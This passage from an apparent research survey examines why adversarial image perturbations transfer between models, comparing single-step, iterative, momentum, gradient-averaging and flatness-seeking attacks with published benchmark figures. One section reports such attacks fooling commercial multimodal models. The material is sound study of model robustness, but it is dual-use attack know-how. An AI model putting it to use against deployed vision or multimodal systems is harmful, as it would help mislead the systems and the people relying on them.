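Iterative attacks transferred better than single-step ones in 22 of the 30 pairings, with an average advantage of 9.5 points over all 30. They transferred worse only when the source was a VGG network and the target belonged to another family.

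Wu and colleagues concluded that the better method depends on how similar the two networks are. The largest gains from iteration did come within a family, but similarity cannot be the whole explanation. It is the same in both directions, yet iteration helped attacks from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 and hurt those from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121. All eight losses had a VGG network as the source, so something about the source matters too. Similarity also fails to explain the 2016 result, in which iteration gained nothing between two copies of Inception v3, even though they are about as similar as separately trained networks can be.

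### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues give the most direct current comparison. They computed all the adversarial images on a ResNet-50, using the same 1,000 pictures and the same perturbation budget of 16/255. The iterative attacks took ten steps, and each step of the plain iterative attack was a tenth of the budget. The table below shows the share of adversarial images that each model mislabelled. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and DiffPure is a defence that cleans the picture with a diffusion model before classifying it.

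| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% | 15.8% |
| Iterative, plain | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
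| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

The plain iterative attack fooled its source model almost every time, but it did worse than the single-step attack on all twelve other models, seven undefended and five defended. On the undefended models, the average success rate was 28.5% for the single-step attack and 19.6% for the plain iterative attack. The single-step attack's advantage is clearer here than it was in 2016.

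The single-step attack's advantage disappears once the iterative attack uses momentum, which makes each step follow a running total of past gradients. Dong and colleagues added momentum for the 2017 NIPS competition on adversarial attacks and won both the targeted and the untargeted track. In the 2026 benchmark, momentum raised the iterative attack's average on the undefended models to 34.3% and put it ahead of the single-step attack on all seven. The single-step attack kept a small lead against DiffPure.

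All three of these basic attacks fooled transformers less often than convolutional networks. The single-step attack fooled ViT on 11.9% of images, and the momentum attack did less than three percentage points better. MEF and OPS, two recent iterative attacks that gather gradients from many altered copies of the image, fooled ViT on 68.4% and 90.6%. An attacker choosing among current methods would use a single step only if saving computation mattered more than fooling the model more often.

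### Step size and the unused budget

Two studies that used ResNets as source models reached opposite results on whether iterative attacks transfer better. In 2018, Wu and colleagues attacked VGG-16 using ResNet-101 as the source, and taking five steps instead of one raised the success rate from 33.1% to 40.0%. In 2026, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the source, and taking ten steps instead of one lowered the success rate from 54.6% to 36.5%. One likely reason for the difference is the step size.

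With ten steps of 1.6 and a limit of 16, a pixel that takes one step in the wrong direction ends at 12.8 at most. With five steps of 5 and a limit of 15, a pixel can take its first step in the wrong direction and still reach the limit. The table compares the three experiments by the total distance a pixel could travel.

| Experiment | Steps | Total travel, as a multiple of the budget | Average lead on undefended targets |
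|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 of 1.6 | 1.00 | Single step, by 8.9 points |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 20 of 1 | 1.25 | Single step, by 4.6 points |
| Wu and colleagues | 5 of 5 | 1.67 | Iterative, by 9.5 points |

The iterative attack transferred better relative to the single-step attack when it had more room to use its whole budget. Three experiments with different networks and different numbers of steps can't prove that this was the cause, but a larger perturbation can certainly improve transfer, even when it barely helps against the source. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the budget from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source rose by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%.

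Another benchmark makes it possible to estimate how much of the budget goes unused. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, which they updated in 2025, compared 23 transfer attacks with a plain iterative baseline. They reported the visibility of each attack by several measures, including the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square pixel change}}.$$

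At a budget of 16, the plain iterative attack's ratio was 28.1, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of 10.0. With momentum, the ratio was 24.9, which corresponds to a change of 14.6. A single-step attack would typically change pixels by close to 16. The plain iterative attack's perturbations were therefore about two thirds as large as those of the other two, under the same nominal budget.

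Larger perturbations account for only part of momentum's advantage. At a budget of 8, which the benchmark also covers, the plain attack from ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on 53.9% of pictures and the momentum attack on 67.2%. Momentum's perturbations were about a fifth larger. A straight line through the plain attack's results at the two budgets suggests that the extra size accounts for about 5.5 points, or about 40% of the gap. The same calculation for a vision transformer gives about 40%. These estimates are crude because each line is drawn through only two budgets.

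The direction of the perturbation must matter as well. An attack that randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient typically changed pixels by almost the same amount as the plain attack, 10.2 against 10.0. But it fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of pictures, up from 79.6% with the plain attack, and the transformer on 36.9%, up from 21.2%.

These success rates are much higher than those in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but the two sets of figures are not comparable. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 pictures, all of which the convolutional networks labelled correctly. The source networks may also differ even when they share a name. Wang and colleagues point out that the current standard ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the older ones.

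### How many steps?

Most transfer experiments have used about ten steps, largely by convention. Zhao and colleagues plotted success on the target model against the number of steps and found that this convention favours some attacks over others. Attacks with momentum peaked within ten steps, and further steps sometimes lowered their success. The decline also appeared against a vision transformer and against PubDef, the defence that Sitawarin and colleagues trained against public source models. Attacks that transform the picture before computing each gradient, or that aim at a network's internal features, were still improving at ten steps and needed about 50.

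A ten-step comparison thus measures one attack at its best and another only partway to its best. Zhao and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of success against number of steps. Unequal settings had also produced misleading rankings elsewhere. Several newer attacks seemed better than the resizing attack only because their inventors had averaged the gradient over more copies of the picture.

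In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied step size and step count separately. Researchers usually tie the two together by setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so that no pixel can exceed the budget. Xie and colleagues dropped this rule and clipped any change that went over the budget. They attacked Inception v3 with a combination of momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, using ten step sizes from 1.6 to 16.

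On three undefended networks, success was on average 6.9% higher after 50 steps than after ten. Large steps worked better than small ones there, even though a step of 16 moves a pixel from its original value to the limit at once. On three adversarially trained networks, small steps worked better, and success rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. Xie and colleagues suggest that an undefended target's loss resembles the source's loss closely enough for large steps to find a shared maximum, while a defended target requires a more careful search, but they did not measure the resemblance. When they also deleted random pixels before computing each gradient, success on the defended networks was 15.5% higher after 200 steps than after ten, so longer attacks do not always become less successful on defended networks.

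### Targeted attacks need hundreds of steps

Targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target model gives the chosen label, are much harder to transfer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on the 2017 contest, describes how one team ran ten-step targeted attacks on single networks and tested the resulting images on others. The attacks generally worked on the network they were made on, but on other networks they lowered accuracy and almost never produced the chosen label.

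Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued in *On Success and Simplicity* that researchers had stopped simple targeted attacks too early. They found that these attacks could transfer surprisingly well if they ran until they converged. The best methods at the time used extra data to train a separate model for every target label, which the simple attacks did not need.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports results for its attack after 20, 100 and 300 steps, on twelve pairings of source and target model among four convolutional networks. In all twelve, the target model gave the attacker's chosen label more often with each increase in steps. For the easiest pairing, it did so on 31.4% of images after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. For the hardest, the figures were only 0.3%, 1.0% and 1.3%.

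More steps alone are not enough either. The attacks in that test also used momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. When Zhao and colleagues tried momentum alone in their later benchmark, targeted success stayed below 3% at every step count and declined after an early peak.

Zhao, Liu and Larson also changed the loss. If $l_t$ is the network's raw score for the chosen label $t$ and $p_t$ the resulting probability, the slopes of the usual cross-entropy loss and of their logit loss with respect to that score are

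$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial l_t} = -(1 - p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial(-l_t)}{\partial l_t} = -1.$$

Once the source model gives the chosen label a probability of 0.99, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is a hundredth of its maximum, while the slope of the logit loss is unchanged. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) lists vanishing gradients as one of the special difficulties of targeted attacks. They can't be the only reason the logit loss helps, because a sign step ignores the length of the gradient. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions, since cross-entropy lowers the scores of rival labels as well as raising the chosen label's score.

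In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps and untargeted attacks for 10. The table shows how often each target model assigned the attacker's chosen label to adversarial images computed on ResNet-50.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere Attack | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% |
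| OPS | 19.7% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 24.8% | 45.2% |

Everywhere Attack is designed to place the chosen label in many parts of the picture at once. Wang and colleagues call it the best method that transforms the input, but in their own figures L2T did better on every undefended model. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step, and it was not designed for targeted attacks. With 300 steps, it made Swin give the chosen label 84.3% of the time, close to the 86.4% rate at which it made Swin give any wrong label with ten steps. Targeted transfer between undefended networks is therefore no longer rare, even from a convolutional network to a transformer. The adversarially trained model almost never gave the chosen label, except under OPS.

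These results also suggest a different reading of the 2016 figures for the least-likely-class attack. That attack took only 20 small steps and used no momentum or image transformations. One would now expect a targeted attack that stopped early to transfer poorly, so its results are weak evidence that iteration itself reduces transfer.

### When each kind transfers better

The attacks that transferred best in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark use a generator, a network trained to output a perturbation for any picture in one pass, without taking gradient steps on the picture itself. One of these fooled the vision transformer on 82.1% of pictures, compared with 31.4% for the momentum attack. Another changed the top label of Google's Cloud Vision service on 94 of 100 pictures, compared with 61 for momentum and 55 for the plain iterative attack. The generators need many gradients during training,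 and their perturbations were the easiest to see in a user study. Their success still suggests that the number of steps matters less than how little the attack depends on details specific to its source model.

Among attacks that step along the gradient, a single-step attack transfers better than a plain iterative attack whose steps add up to little more than the perturbation budget. It also transferred better than Wu and colleagues' iterative attack with larger steps when the source was a VGG model and the target came from another family. In 2016 results, the single-step attack had a clearly higher transfer rate, which is an advantage for an attacker who discards the images that fail on the source.

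Iterative attacks transfer better than single-step ones when their steps are large enough to use the perturbation budget and the two networks belong to the same family. With momentum, they also transfer better between families, including from a convolutional network to a transformer, though not against some defences. The attacks that succeed in making the target predict a chosen label all take many steps. The best number of steps depends on the attack and on the target's defences, and an attacker who cannot query the target has to guess it from trials on other networks.

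## Why do some perturbations fit one model too closely, and how is this corrected?

The plain iterative attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark fooled its source model almost every time, but fooled the other undefended models only about one time in five. Researchers usually call this overfitting, by analogy with a network that memorises its training pictures and does badly on new ones. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the adversarial image to the weights that training adjusts, the source model to the training data, and the target models to the test data.

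### A shared part and a private part

Suppose the source model's gradient is the sum of two parts at right angles. A step along the shared part raises the loss of other models too, while a step along the private part raises only the source's loss. If the shared part has length 1 and the private part has length 3, a step of length 1 along the whole gradient moves the image

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.32$$

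in the shared direction. A target that responds only to the shared part therefore gains 0.32 in loss, while the source gains 3.16. If the attacker can shrink the private part to 0.5, a step of the same length gains $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89, on the target. The gain on the source falls to 2.24, so the attacker gives up some strength there.

Repeated steps can make the imbalance worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, worked out where an attack with very many tiny steps ends up if the loss is quadratic near the picture. Let $\gamma$ be the gradient's component along a direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda$, and let $\beta$ be the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The attack moves the image along that direction by

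$$\gamma\,\frac{e^{\beta\lambda} - 1}{\lambda},$$

or by $\gamma\beta$ if the curvature is zero. Take a gradient with shared and private components of 1 each, and set $\beta$ to 1. A single step moves the image by 1 in both directions. If the loss has a curvature of 2 along the private direction and none along the shared one, the iterative attack moves it by 3.2 and 1. The shared part of the movement, as a fraction of its total length, falls from 0.71 to 0.30.

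But if the curvature lies along the shared direction, the same calculation raises this fraction to 0.95. Under the overfitting account, iteration can therefore help or harm transfer, which fits the mixed results of the 2018 tests by Wu and colleagues. They also saw a possible sign of overfitting in targeted attacks. Long attacks transferred worse than short ones when the steps were small, but better when the steps were large.

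Which part of the gradient is shared depends on the target. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that adjusts the source model while it computes the perturbation, optionally with the help of a second model. A stronger second model shifted the gains towards targets with its own type of architecture, whether convolutional or transformer. The paper also concludes that optimising harder on the source does not by itself improve transfer.

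### Averaging over noisy copies

Wu and colleagues proposed that much of the private part comes from fine roughness in the source's loss surface. Two accurate networks should have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, they reasoned, but each has its own small ripples, and the gradient at a single point follows those ripples. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times and average the gradients:

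$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla J(x + \xi_i), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

With enough noisy copies, the averaged gradient is the gradient of a blurred loss surface. Along any one direction, blurring multiplies the slope of a ripple of wavelength $L$ by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/L^2}$. At the noise level used, $\sigma = 15$ on the 0–255 scale, a ripple with a wavelength of 30 units keeps less than 1% of its slope, while one with a wavelength of 150 units keeps 82%.

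If the private parts at the sampled points are unrelated, averaging $m$ copies divides the private part's length by about $\sqrt{m}$, so shrinking it from 3 to 0.5 would take 36 copies. With 20 copies, the number used in most of the ImageNet tests, it would shrink to 0.67, and the gain on the target would be 0.83.

One experiment tested for the two parts in real networks, with a ResNet-34 as the source and a DenseNet-121 as the target. The source's gradient for a photograph of a table lamp was split into a component along the averaged gradient and a remainder at right angles to it. A small step along either one fooled the source. On the target, a small step along the averaged gradient changed the label, but even a large step along the remainder did not. This result comes from only one photograph, but in a test on 5,000 images, the averaged gradient also pointed closer to the target's gradient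 than the source's plain gradient did, and averaging more copies improved the match.

The table shows how often their attacks fooled the target model. The ImageNet figures are averages over 20 pairings of five networks.

| Test | Plain gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 to DenseNet, single step | 71.6% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 to DenseNet, five steps | 85.9% | 97.6% |
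| ImageNet, single step | 39.5% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet, iterative | 47.4% | 71.6% |

Both iterative ImageNet attacks computed 100 gradients per image, but the plain attack took 100 small steps and the averaged attack took five large ones. The single-step comparison is cleaner because both versions move nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, so the size of the perturbation can't explain the difference. It also shows that overfitting does not require repeated steps, since averaging added about 25 points to the single-step attack. This suggests that the gradient at the original image already has a large component specific to the model used to compute it.

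Averaging hardly improved attacks from LeNet, a small network with only 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues suggest that LeNet's decision boundary differs too much from those of the better networks, which would leave little shared gradient for averaging to uncover. On ImageNet, the success rate of attacks from VGG-13 on ResNet-152 rose from 14.3% to 33.5%, still far below the average. Some of the gradient specific to VGG networks may stay the same throughout the neighbourhood of an image, so averaging over that neighbourhood would not remove it.

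### One change, two benefits

An attack that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image should produce adversarial images that withstand noise. Wu and colleagues tested whether these images also withstand other changes. They made adversarial images on DenseNet-121 with ResNet-34 as the target, then rotated, blurred or compressed them, or added noise. They measured the destruction rate, as Kurakin and colleagues had done with printed photographs. The images made with averaged gradients survived all four changes much better than those made with plain gradients, even though the attack had averaged only over Gaussian noise.

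This is the most direct experimental evidence of a link between stability and transfer, because one change to the attack improved both. Tabacof and Valle had only conjectured such a link. However, the experiment does not show that stability causes transfer. The averaged attack may simply have pushed images further past the decision boundary, which would help them stay adversarial both after a blur and on a different network. Ruling this out would require comparing images that lie equally far past the boundary.

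### Momentum, transformed copies and variance tuning

Momentum averages gradients along the attack's path instead of around one point. At each step the attacker updates a running total,

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla J(x_t)}{\|\nabla J(x_t)\|_1},$$

and moves along its sign. The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep, and is usually 1. Suppose the shared part of the gradient is 1 at every step, while the private part alternates between 3 and −3. After nine steps the total contains 9 units of shared gradient and 3 of private gradient, so a step of length 1 along it gains 0.95 on the target instead of 0.32. If the private part always points the same way, momentum does not reduce it at all.

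*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) tested iterative attacks crafted on a ResNet-50 against eight other ImageNet networks. Adding momentum raised the average success rate from 23.1% to 28.3%. Some of this gain probably came from using more of the perturbation budget, as in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues.

Averaging over noisy copies worked better than momentum in a comparison by Wu and colleagues. All the attacks took five steps of the same size. Over six pairings, success averaged 58% with momentum, 70% with noisy copies and 81% with both, so the two methods evidently remove partly different errors.

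A third approach replaces noise with changes that leave the object recognisable, such as resizing, shifting or rotation. Like the attack used to make the 3D-printed turtle, it averages gradients over many altered copies, so the perturbation can't depend on exactly how the image lines up with the source model's pixel grid. In tests by Gubri and colleagues, random resizing and padding raised the plain iterative attack's success rate from 23.1% to 47.1%.

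The choice of transformation matters. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared several on attacks from ResNet-50 to ConViT, a vision transformer:

| Change made to the copies | Success on the target |
|---|---|
| None (momentum only) | 13.7% |
| Elastic distortion | 23.0% |
| Thin plate spline, a smooth warp | 37.5% |
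| Affine: shift, rotate, scale, shear | 41.3% |
| Perspective, as from a new camera angle | 49.3% |

Adding variety does not by itself make a transformation more useful. The two warps can alter a picture in more ways than a change of perspective can, yet they helped less. Liang and colleagues suspect that warping distorts the object's geometry and so disrupts the gradient's direction.

Variance tuning corrects the gradient by comparing it with gradients nearby. The correction is

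$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla J(x')\big] - \nabla J(x),$$

where $x'$ ranges over neighbours of the current image, and the attacker adds it to the gradient before each momentum update. If both gradients come from the same step, $\nabla J(x)$ cancels and leaves the average over neighbours, as in the method of Wu and colleagues. The original attack instead takes the correction from the previous step. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, variance tuning raised the momentum attack's average success on seven undefended targets from 34.3% to 54.6%. Its success on the source stayed above 99%, so a test on the source alone would have missed the improvement.

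Attackers can also average over several source models, since the features specific to each model should differ. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image still helps in this case. Using three ResNets together as the source, Wu and colleagues pushed the true label out of DenseNet-121's top five on 43.0% of images with plain gradients and 75.5% with gradients averaged over noisy copies.

### Searching for flat maxima

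A flat maximum is a point of high loss whose neighbours also have high loss. Some researchers who study training believe that networks generalise better when their weights lie in a flat region of the training loss. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, applied the idea to adversarial images. Their attack looks for a high loss but penalises steep slopes nearby:

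$$\max_{x^{adv}}\;\Big[J(x^{adv}) - \lambda \max_{x'} \|\nabla J(x')\|_2\Big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over a small neighbourhood of $x^{adv}$. The inner maximum takes too long to compute, so they first approximated it with one random neighbour per step. On seven models other than the source, Inception v3, the penalty added an average of 5.3 percentage points to the plain iterative attack and 7.2 to the momentum attack.

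Gubri and colleagues suggest that flatness might help because the target's loss surface may resemble the source's but be slightly shifted. An image on a narrow peak of the source's surface may then have a low loss on the target, while an image on a broad peak keeps a high one. Suppose a peak of height $h$ and width $w$ has a loss of $h\,e^{-s^2/2w^2}$ at distance $s$ from its centre, and a model errs when its loss exceeds 3. With a shift of 2, an image at the centre of a source peak of height 10 and width 1 has a loss of only 1.4 on the target. An image on a peak of height 6 and width 4 has a loss of 5.3 and still fools the target. Flatness doesn't help if the peak is too low, however. An image on a very broad peak of height 2.5 fools neither model, and a completely flat loss would give the attacker no gradient to follow.

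### Does flatness cause transfer, or only accompany it?

PGN, the full attack by Ge and colleagues, improves transfer far more than the flatness penalty did in their first test. Perturbations made on Inception v3 fooled six other models on an average of 72.8% of images, compared with 33.6% for the momentum attack. But PGN also averages gradients at 20 random neighbours of the image at each step, which would reduce the part of the perturbation specific to the source model even without the penalty.

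Niu and colleagues provide the figures needed to separate the two effects. They attacked a ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on eight other models, three of which had been trained on adversarial images.

| Attack | Average success on the other eight models |
|---|---|
| Momentum | 28.6% |
| Momentum, gradients averaged over random neighbours | 63.7% |
| PGN | 73.8% |
| Gradient-guided sampling | 79.9% |

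PGN beats momentum by 45 points, and neighbour averaging alone beats it by 35. The other ten may come from the flatness penalty, though differences in how widely the attacks sample could also contribute. Averaging also flattened the loss around the images, so it is unclear even for the first 35 points whether the flatter loss helped or was a by-product of a better gradient.

PGN's images had flatter surroundings than those from random sampling, but their peak loss was lower. Niu and colleagues argue that this makes PGN less successful, and designed gradient-guided sampling to achieve both flat surroundings and a high loss. The method samples each new neighbour at a random distance in the direction that increases the loss, according to the previous neighbour's gradient. When they chose the direction from a running total of the gradients instead, success on the other models dropped to 58.8%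 because the samples became too similar. The best attack had both flat surroundings and a high loss, so its success does not show how much flatness alone contributes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* that PGN can settle on a small flat spot surrounded by steep loss. They combined two measures within a radius $\xi$ of the image: the largest difference in loss between the image and any neighbour, and $\xi$ times the steepest slope. For a round neighbourhood, the second measure already limits the first, because the loss cannot change by more than the steepest slope times the distance. An attack that actually minimised the steepest slope could not settle on a spot with steep loss inside the radius. The problem can still arise in practice because attacks sample only a few points, and steep regions may also lie outside the radius.

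Their combined attack did transfer better, fooling six undefended networks on 91.9% of images from Inception v3, compared with 87.0% for PGN. But the reason may not be their measure of flatness. At each sampled point the attack computes four gradients, $g_0$ to $g_3$, and follows

$$g_0 + g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + \lambda_f\big[\beta_f(g_1 - g_0) + (1 - \beta_f)(g_3 - g_2)\big].$$

The terms in square brackets represent flatness. With the published settings, $\beta_f$ is 0.5 and $\lambda_f$ is about 0.003, so the four gradients have weights of 0.998, 1.002, 0.998 and 1.002. The attack therefore follows almost exactly the plain sum of four nearby gradients. Consistent with this, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports an ablation in which leaving out $g_1 + g_2 + g_3$ and keeping the flatness terms made the attack much less successful. PGN is also close to an average, since it gives equal weight to the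 gradient at a random neighbour and the gradient a small step downhill from there.

Gubri and colleagues offer evidence from the space of the network's weights, without averaging over nearby images. A region of this space is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect the training loss. They took a trained ResNet-50, trained it for a few more epochs with a high, constant learning rate, and saved the weights four times per epoch. The saved weights lay in a flatter region than the original ones, and the adversarial images made with them also lay in flatter regions of image space.

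Averaging the saved weights into a single network and attacking it with the plain iterative method raised success on the eight targets from 23.1% to 50.3%. Switching to a different saved network at each step of the attack raised it to 70.9%. Adding random noise to the original weights achieved only 31.4%, so it matters how the weights vary.

The single averaged network is the strongest evidence here that flatness plays a causal role, since the attack was unchanged and used only one network. But flatness is only one of many ways the extra training changed the network's gradients. Switching between networks improved the results further, which suggests that variety among source models helps separately.

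The theory is incomplete too. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical account of why flatness should improve transfer, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) makes the same admission. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) supplies part of the answer with an upper bound,

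$$R_T(x) \;\le\; \max_{\|e\|_2 \le \rho} R_S(x + e) \;+\; \frac{1}{c_1}D \;+\; \text{smaller terms}.$$

Here $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the attacker's risk of failure on the source and target models, and $D$ measures how much the two sets of models differ. The first term is small only if the attack works at the image and throughout a ball around it, so minimizing it favors maxima that are both high and flat. If the models differ greatly, $D$ dominates the bound, and a flat maximum on the source does not guarantee transfer. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* derives a bound with the same three components. Neither bound implies that an image in a steep region will fail to transfer.

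### Perturbations whose parts depend on each other

Zhang and colleagues look for overfitting inside the perturbation itself. Divide it into regions, and let $v(S)$ be the rise in the source's loss when the attacker applies only the regions in $S$. For a perturbation with just two regions, their interaction is

$$I_{ab} = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}).$$

With more regions, one averages this difference over the possible combinations of the others.

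In the earlier two-pixel example, where the loss rises by $2a + b - 3ab$, the iterative attack ends at (1, −1). The two changes add 2 and −1 to the loss separately but 4 together, so the interaction is 3. The single step ends at (1, 1), where the changes add 2 and 1 separately but 0 together, so the interaction is −3. Kurakin and colleagues had attributed the failure of iterative images after printing to similar fine adjustments between pixels.

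Under the general theorem, an iterative attack produces at least as much total interaction as a single step of the same strength. The theorem applies to infinitely many tiny steps on a quadratic loss, without the sign and clipping operations. These simplifications matter because step size and clipping determine how much of its perturbation budget a real iterative attack uses.

Zhang and colleagues proposed that perturbations with more interaction transfer less well. They reason that strong interactions tend to push an image towards one particular wrong label, and that other networks may rank the wrong labels differently. As partial support, they cite the finding that iterative images transfer less well than single-step ones, but tests by Wu and colleagues had already contradicted that finding in most pairings.

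Their own experiment does not depend on that finding. They made perturbations of equal L2 length for 50 ImageNet pictures, using two ResNets and two DenseNets, and found a strong negative correlation between interaction on the source model and the effect on the target model. Separate proofs, under similar simplifications, show that twelve methods of improving transfer all reduce interactions. These methods include momentum, averaging over noisy copies, a flatness attack, and using an adversarially trained source.

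A shared side effect might not cause the improvement, so changing the interactions directly gives better evidence. Transfer improved when the researchers added a penalty on interactions to the attack. It also usually improved when they took existing methods and removed steps that could increase interactions.

### Large multimodal models

Multimodal models, which process both pictures and text, differ from image classifiers in their training and output, so attacking them shows whether these corrections work beyond closely related networks. Niu and colleagues made adversarial images on three classifiers and showed them to five commercial multimodal models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, the models classified 79.2% of the clean pictures correctly. Momentum lowered this only to 74.7%, while PGN lowered it to 56.8% and gradient-guided sampling to 47.5%. The methods that averaged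 over neighbours had also transferred best between ordinary classifiers.

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Yuan, Mao and colleagues also explained transfer to these models by treating the gradient as a mixture of a shared part and a source-specific part. They tested 15 models from seven vendors and reported that suppressing the source-specific part improves transfer. Their attack also changed which image features the perturbation is optimized to match, so its lead over earlier attacks reflects both changes.

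*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that perturbations transferred better from robust systems to non-robust ones than in the opposite direction, both for classifiers and for vision-language models. Its sensitivity maps showed compact areas tied to the picture's content for the robust systems, and broader, noisier areas for the non-robust ones. This asymmetry would be expected if training for robustness removes much of the part of a model's gradient that is specific to that model. A robust model can therefore be a useful source for attacking less robust ones.

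## Do different models place their decision boundaries close together?

Removing the part of a gradient that is specific to the source model helps an attacker only if the source and target models have decision boundaries that lie close together, at least in the directions an attacker is likely to follow. Florian Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between models' boundaries in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, the 2017 paper that also counted orthogonal adversarial directions.

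### Distances along a line

Nobody can map a whole boundary in hundreds of dimensions, so they followed straight lines out of each test picture and recorded where the label changed. Each line runs from the picture $x$ towards a second point:

- in the legitimate direction, the nearest test picture that belongs to a different class;
- in the adversarial direction, an adversarial image computed on the source model;
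- in the random direction, an input drawn uniformly at random, on condition that the source model gives it a different label from $x$.

Let $d$ be a vector of length 1 along the line. A model's minimum distance is how far one must go before its label changes, and the gap between two models is the difference between their minimum distances:

$$m_f = \min\{\,t > 0 : f(x + t\,d) \neq f(x)\,\}, \qquad \text{gap} = |m_{f_1} - m_{f_2}|.$$

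Suppose that, along a given line, the source's label changes at a distance of 2 and the target's at 2.4. A perturbation of length 2.2 fools only the source, while one of length 2.5 fools both. Any perturbation that overshoots the source's boundary by more than the gap between the two boundaries will transfer, unless the target's label changes back further along the line.

As an image moves further from the original photograph, a network that has misclassified it sometimes returns to the correct label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved a photograph along the gradient of one ImageNet network, VGG-16, and tested the resulting images on another, ResNet-152. ResNet-152 soon made a mistake, but it returned to the correct label at least twice before it stayed wrong.

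### Digits and malware

Tramèr and colleagues compared logistic regression, a support vector machine (a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples) and a neural network. They trained all three on MNIST and again on DREBIN, the collection of Android programs.

The boundaries were nearest to the inputs in adversarial directions, further away in legitimate ones and furthest in random ones. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the minimum distance from the input to the source model's boundary in all three types of direction. In the legitimate direction on MNIST, for example, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from the digit, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 away from logistic regression's. The DREBIN measurements showed the same pattern, but they are more artificial because the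 search moved through fractional feature values, whereas a real program either has a feature or lacks it.

Some of this closeness is unavoidable. If two models correctly label a 4 and a nearby 9, both boundaries must cross the line between those digits. Random directions have no such constraint, so the small gaps there are more surprising. However, on MNIST these directions are fairly similar to one another. The digits are mostly black and uniform noise is grey on average, so moving towards any noise picture mainly brightens the background. Two such directions from an entirely black picture are only about 41° apart, whereas unrelated directions in 784 dimensions would be almost perpendicular.

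The gaps between decision boundaries in the adversarial direction were much larger when the source model was a support vector machine than when it was another model. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because their support vector machine learned to separate each class from all the others, which gives the attacker a different problem. Even models trained on the same data, then, don't always have small gaps between their boundaries.

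### What adversarial training did to the gap

They then used an undefended MNIST network as the source and an adversarially trained one as the target. In the adversarial direction, the source's boundary was 1.64 away on average. The gap was 0.32 when the target was undefended and 0.63 when it was adversarially trained. The average length needed to cross both boundaries was therefore at most

$$1.64 + 0.32 = 1.96 \quad\text{(undefended)}, \qquad 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 \quad\text{(adversarially trained)}.$$

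Adversarial training nearly doubled the gap but raised this total by only 16%. The attack budget was 5, more than twice the total, so the attacks still transferred. To stop a typical attack, the gap would have needed to exceed 3.36. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such defences leave the boundary roughly where it was and mainly cause gradient masking.

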